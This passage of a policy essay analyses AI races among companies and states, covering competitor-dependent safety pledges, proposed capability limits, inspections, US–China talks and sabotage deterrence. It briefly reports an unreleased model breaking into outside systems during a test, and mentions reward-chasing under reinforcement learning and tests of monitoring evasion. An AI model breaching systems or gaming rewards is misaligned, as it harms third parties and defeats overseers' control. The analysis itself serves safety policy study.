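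In the original race example, going fast lowered the total risk only if the rival's risk was above 57.5%. Almost the whole range is below that, so a developer that gave the possibilities any reasonable weights would go carefully. One that assumed the worst would consider only the top of the range, 58%, and go fast. If the rival was going to speed up anyway, the break-even point was about 46%, and the range is too wide to show whether going fast would lower the total risk.

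Even if better tests of known developers showed that the risk from them was exactly 30%, the overall range would still run from 21% to 51%. If intelligence agencies instead established that a secret project had only a 10% chance of winning, the range would be 18–46%, and the developer should go carefully in both versions of the race.

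## Acting while doubt about a rival remains

A developer that puts the risk from a rival anywhere between 14% and 58% still has to decide what to promise, what to build and how fast to go. It can compare its options by asking four questions:

1. How does the policy turn out if the rival is hostile or careless?
2. How does it turn out if the rival is neither?
3. Does it give the rival a reason to become more dangerous?
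4. How easily could the developer or government reverse it after learning more?

| Policy | If the rival is hostile or careless | If it is neither | Risk of provoking it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowering safeguards when a competitor's are weaker** | Keeps the company competitive but adds to the danger | Gives up safety for nothing | Moderate, since competitors may respond in kind | Partly, as nobody can recall a stolen or openly released model |
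| **Agreed limits with inspections** | The rival may cheat in secret | Both gain time for safety work | Low | Yes, unless cheating has already cost too much ground |
| **Threatening to sabotage the rival's AI** | May slow it down, or start a war | Gives it a reason to hide its work | High | The threat is, but an attack is not |
| **Racing** | May stop the rival from winning | Adds danger for nothing | High | Only if the rival also slows down |

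### Promises that depend on competitors

Some AI companies have written their doubts about competitors into their safety policies. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. OpenAI still used this framework to assess its Astra model in *Path to Astra* in September 2026, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it had been preparing a new version since August.

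Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It has since dropped that promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It recommends standards for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Instead it makes three narrower promises:

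| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
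| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

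OpenAI and Anthropic respond to doubt about competitors in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its standard until it confirms that a competitor has released something dangerous, so suspicion alone should change nothing. Anthropic has promised to delay only when it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all the relevant competitors are careful. It expects that it will often know too little to tell, and one secretive company could release it from the promise to delay when all competitors are careful. If six competitors each had an independent 90% chance of providing strong evidence of care, the chance that all six would do so is only 53%. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. It has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

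Clauses like these guard against exploitation, because a careful company that stopped alone could lose customers, researchers and influence over regulation to a careless one. But Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, and in the race example one developer's caution raised the total risk only if the rival's risk was above 57.5%.

If each company expects the worst of the others, the same clauses can lower everyone's standard. Suppose two companies both have safeguards that deserve 80 points out of 100. Neither can see the other's safeguards clearly, so each assumes the other's are 20 points weaker than they are and lets its own drop to 5 points above that estimate. Each thinks the other is at 60, so both drop to 65. At the next review, each thinks the other is at 45, so both drop to 50. After five reviews, both are at 5, and each still believes it is more careful than the other.

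The standards fall because each company underestimates the other by more than its margin. If each underestimated the other by only 3 points, the rule would let it drop only as far as 82. Both would already be below that, at 80, so they would stay there. OpenAI's promise to confirm a change before responding should keep the error small, as long as OpenAI does not treat a competitor's silence as proof of weak safeguards.

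A company can also excuse its own risk by pointing to everyone else's. If five developers each impose an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10%. Each can say that stopping alone would lower the total only to about 8%, although it would fall to zero if all five stopped. Anthropic has a partial check on such arguments. If it relies on one when the industry's overall risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Making the comparison public lets outsiders dispute the company's view of its rivals.

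### Agreeing on limits

A common standard would reduce companies' guesswork about their rivals. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed one in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

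Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where to set the limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, a company that expects its competitors to cheat has no more reason to hold back than before.

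OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if choosing among ten equally likely possibilities. Researchers often express the same quantity as "loss", and lower is better on both scales. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a week earlier, despite their commercial value.

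Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the details. The main drawback is that loss measures a model only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, and this can make it far more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a general index of capability:

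| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also objects that developers could easily manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want.

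These objections matter more between rivals that distrust each other. A company that obeyed the limit would still suspect its competitors of making up the difference with reinforcement learning, and would have a reason to do the same. Kaplan would combine measures including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. This delay would address the problem of stronger unreleased systems that outsiders cannot test, but only an auditor with access to internal records could confirm that a company had waited.

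### What inspectors could see

Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but a rival can use the same access to learn how to copy a system or where to attack it. Katzke and Futerman discuss this trade-off between transparency and security in connection with superintelligence.

An American evaluator has already met this problem inside an American company. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the removals and which conclusions depended on the missing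 evidence, so a reader who trusts METR still learns a good deal, though a Chinese official might not trust it.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Competitors would find this more convincing if they had a say in choosing the evaluators.

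Military AI is harder for governments to inspect than nuclear weapons, as the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Nuclear weapons depend on specialised plants that inspectors can find and count. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical and are used throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to rule out military uses. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

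They propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards for military systems, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because members could charge governments more and outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. In Jervis's terms, the standards would help states tell offensive forces from defensive ones. They would do less to protect against carelessness, because a civilian research model that escaped control could be as dangerous as a military one.

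### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk but have agreed on little that anyone could verify. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (Axios, September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. "The AI arms race has a new front" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

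The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026). Careful and careless governments would both say such things, so the statements are weak evidence of how a government behaves.

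The incident channel is more useful because it doesn't require much trust. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese networks, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation. China would have reason to doubt the warning, but it could check it against what it saw on its own networks. Setting up the channel costs little, threatens nobody and remains worthwhile even if the other side turns out to be hostile.

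### Slowing down without an agreement

The usual objection to the US slowing AI development alone is that China would overtake it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than many people think, because Chinese developers progress partly by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that have already worked and sometimes obtain secrets. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow so closely.

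Suppose the American lead is six months, and American developers spend a year working at half speed. If China kept its full pace, it would make 12 months of progress to America's six and catch up. But if half of China's progress came from following the Americans, and that half slowed in proportion, China would make only nine months of progress and remain three months behind. The share of China's progress that comes from following is invented here, and the effect would weaken as China got closer, because it would have less left to copy.

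The article also considers having American developers wait longer before releasing finished models. This would probably preserve the American lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But it would not slow the growth of capabilities, and the developers could keep using the unreleased models themselves. Delaying release therefore does more to prevent a rival from copying models than to reduce the risk of losing control of one inside a laboratory.

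### Threatening a rival's AI projects

A state that cannot get an agreement might try to stop its rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centres or power supplies. The three call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear powers. They think it could hold states back long enough to develop AI slowly and safely, and that governments should try to make it more stable.

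Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and gives his probability for each claim, assuming that the ones before it are true:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone | About 70% |
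| China then attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. Delaney's figures also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, or two such confrontations for every three cases in which sabotage works as intended. Some would stop at cyberattacks, but all would be conflicts between two nuclear powers, caused by a policy meant to prevent a catastrophe.

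Critics object that nobody knows when an attack would be justified. A nuclear strike is a single, obvious event, but computing power and automated research grow gradually, so a leader could advance in steps too small to provoke a response. Delaney answers that an unclear threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, yet it is probably more cautious than it would be if NATO never fired. A state could also start with minor sabotage and leave time for talks before escalating.

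Because the threshold for attack is unclear, a state that assumes the worst will attack too readily, perhaps because it mistakes an ordinary data centre for a secret project, while a state that waits for proof may be too late to stop its rival. The threat of attack also gives even a peaceful rival a reason to conceal its work, so other states would know less about how carefully it was building AI.

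Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, writes that a state could avert attacks on its AI projects by protecting them so well that an attack would probably fail, by threatening to retaliate, or by reassuring its rival, for example through transparency or technology sharing. Threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage or assassination, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

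Protecting data centres conflicts with mutual assured AI malfunction, just as missile defences conflicted with nuclear deterrence before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If one side's projects could survive any attack, the other side's threat would no longer restrain it. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour this form of deterrence should want data centres in remote places and without the highest level of cybersecurity. But weaker security would make a dangerous model easier to steal, and the thief might be more careless than the owner. People who prefer an American lead should want the opposite, including hardened data centres and a credible threat of severe retaliation.

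### What nuclear weapons still protect

States would have less reason to attack or race if falling behind in AI did not put their survival at risk. In the same collection, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect the side that fell behind. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all its weapons at once, and could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. A perfect defence against retaliation would be just as hard to test. Even a state with a huge economic and military advantage from AI could not safely invade such an opponent.

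If Fearon is right, governments should fear domination less, which weakens one of the main reasons for racing. In the race example, if losing to a safe rival is a fifth as bad as a catastrophe instead of half as bad, the break-even point for going fast rises from 15% to 47%.

Nuclear weapons would not protect anyone from an AI system that had escaped control. They also would not deter small groups from using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which Fearon considers a more serious threat than war between great powers. A state that fell behind could lose a great deal of wealth and influence without being invaded. Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces might attack first, so governments have a reason to keep those forces visibly able to survive an attack.

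### Whether speed reduces the danger

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make war less likely. She believes the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when states may miscalculate because they do not know their rivals' capabilities or intentions. A quick and transparent race would shorten that period and give states a common understanding of the risks. AGI might then help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

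Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers the speed itself dangerous. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will worsen as AI grows more capable. Like Mueller, he warns that a state might strike first if it feared for its nuclear deterrent.

A rough calculation can compare the two dangers. Suppose AGI would arrive in two years with a race and in five without one, and that each year before it arrives carries a 2% chance of war through miscalculation. Racing reduces the chance of such a war from about 10% to 4%. But in the earlier race example, hurrying raised a developer's risk of catastrophe from 5% to 20%, which outweighs the reduced chance of war. If a war and a catastrophe are equally bad, racing is safer only when the chance of war exceeds about 6% a year.

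Kreps's argument supports openness more strongly than speed. States could share information about their capabilities without hurrying, whereas racing developers have more to hide. But rivals that learn through openness that they are nearly level may cut safety further. The arrival of AGI also might not end the uncertainty. If AI keeps improving with no clear endpoint, states will go on wondering who is ahead.

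Recent events give Brundage's argument some support. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost". The pauses show that competition does not always prevent caution. But OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, and it now wants common rules so that careful companies do not fall behind.

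Some developers have a different reason to stay ahead. Amodei argues that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread because competitors want to attract the same staff and customers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

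### Deciding how cautious to be

Worst-case planning is much better suited to precautions that don't alarm rivals than to ones that do. Suppose a precaution costs 2 and reduces the loss from a hostile or careless rival from 100 to 60. It is worth taking if the chance of facing such a rival is above 5%. Now suppose a second precaution has the same cost and benefit but would also frighten one in ten rivals who are neither hostile nor careless into doing something that causes a loss of 100. It is worth taking only if the chance is above 24%. A government that isn't sure whether the chance is 5% or 20% can take the first precaution with little hesitation but should not take the second.

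Harmless precautions include testing and containing one's own systems, protecting models from thieves, preparing hospitals and networks for attacks, and research on how to verify agreements. Planning these for the worst case makes sense because they are useful even if the rival is careful, and are unlikely to cause a disaster themselves. Secret projects, threats of sabotage and attempts to win a race are different, because they can make a peaceful rival dangerous. A government or company could therefore proceed as follows:

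1. **Sort the precautions by how they would look to a peaceful rival.** The test is whether the rival would become less safe or have a new reason to hurry. A heavily protected data centre may look like preparation for a race, so its owner should explain what it is for.
2. **Take the harmless ones first.** Size them for the worst plausible case, within a budget that leaves enough for more likely dangers.
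3. **Estimate two ranges for each threatening measure.** One is the chance that the rival is hostile or careless enough to justify it, and the other is the chance that the measure would provoke a rival that is not.
4. **Compare those ranges with the break-even point.** If the measure is worthwhile throughout both ranges, take it. If it is worthwhile nowhere in them, drop it.
5. **If the answer changes within the ranges, choose the most reversible option.** A short delay or a trial inspection may also narrow the ranges.
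6. **Write down what evidence would change the decision, and set a date to look for it.** If nothing the rival could do would count in its favour, the estimate needs correcting before anyone acts on it.
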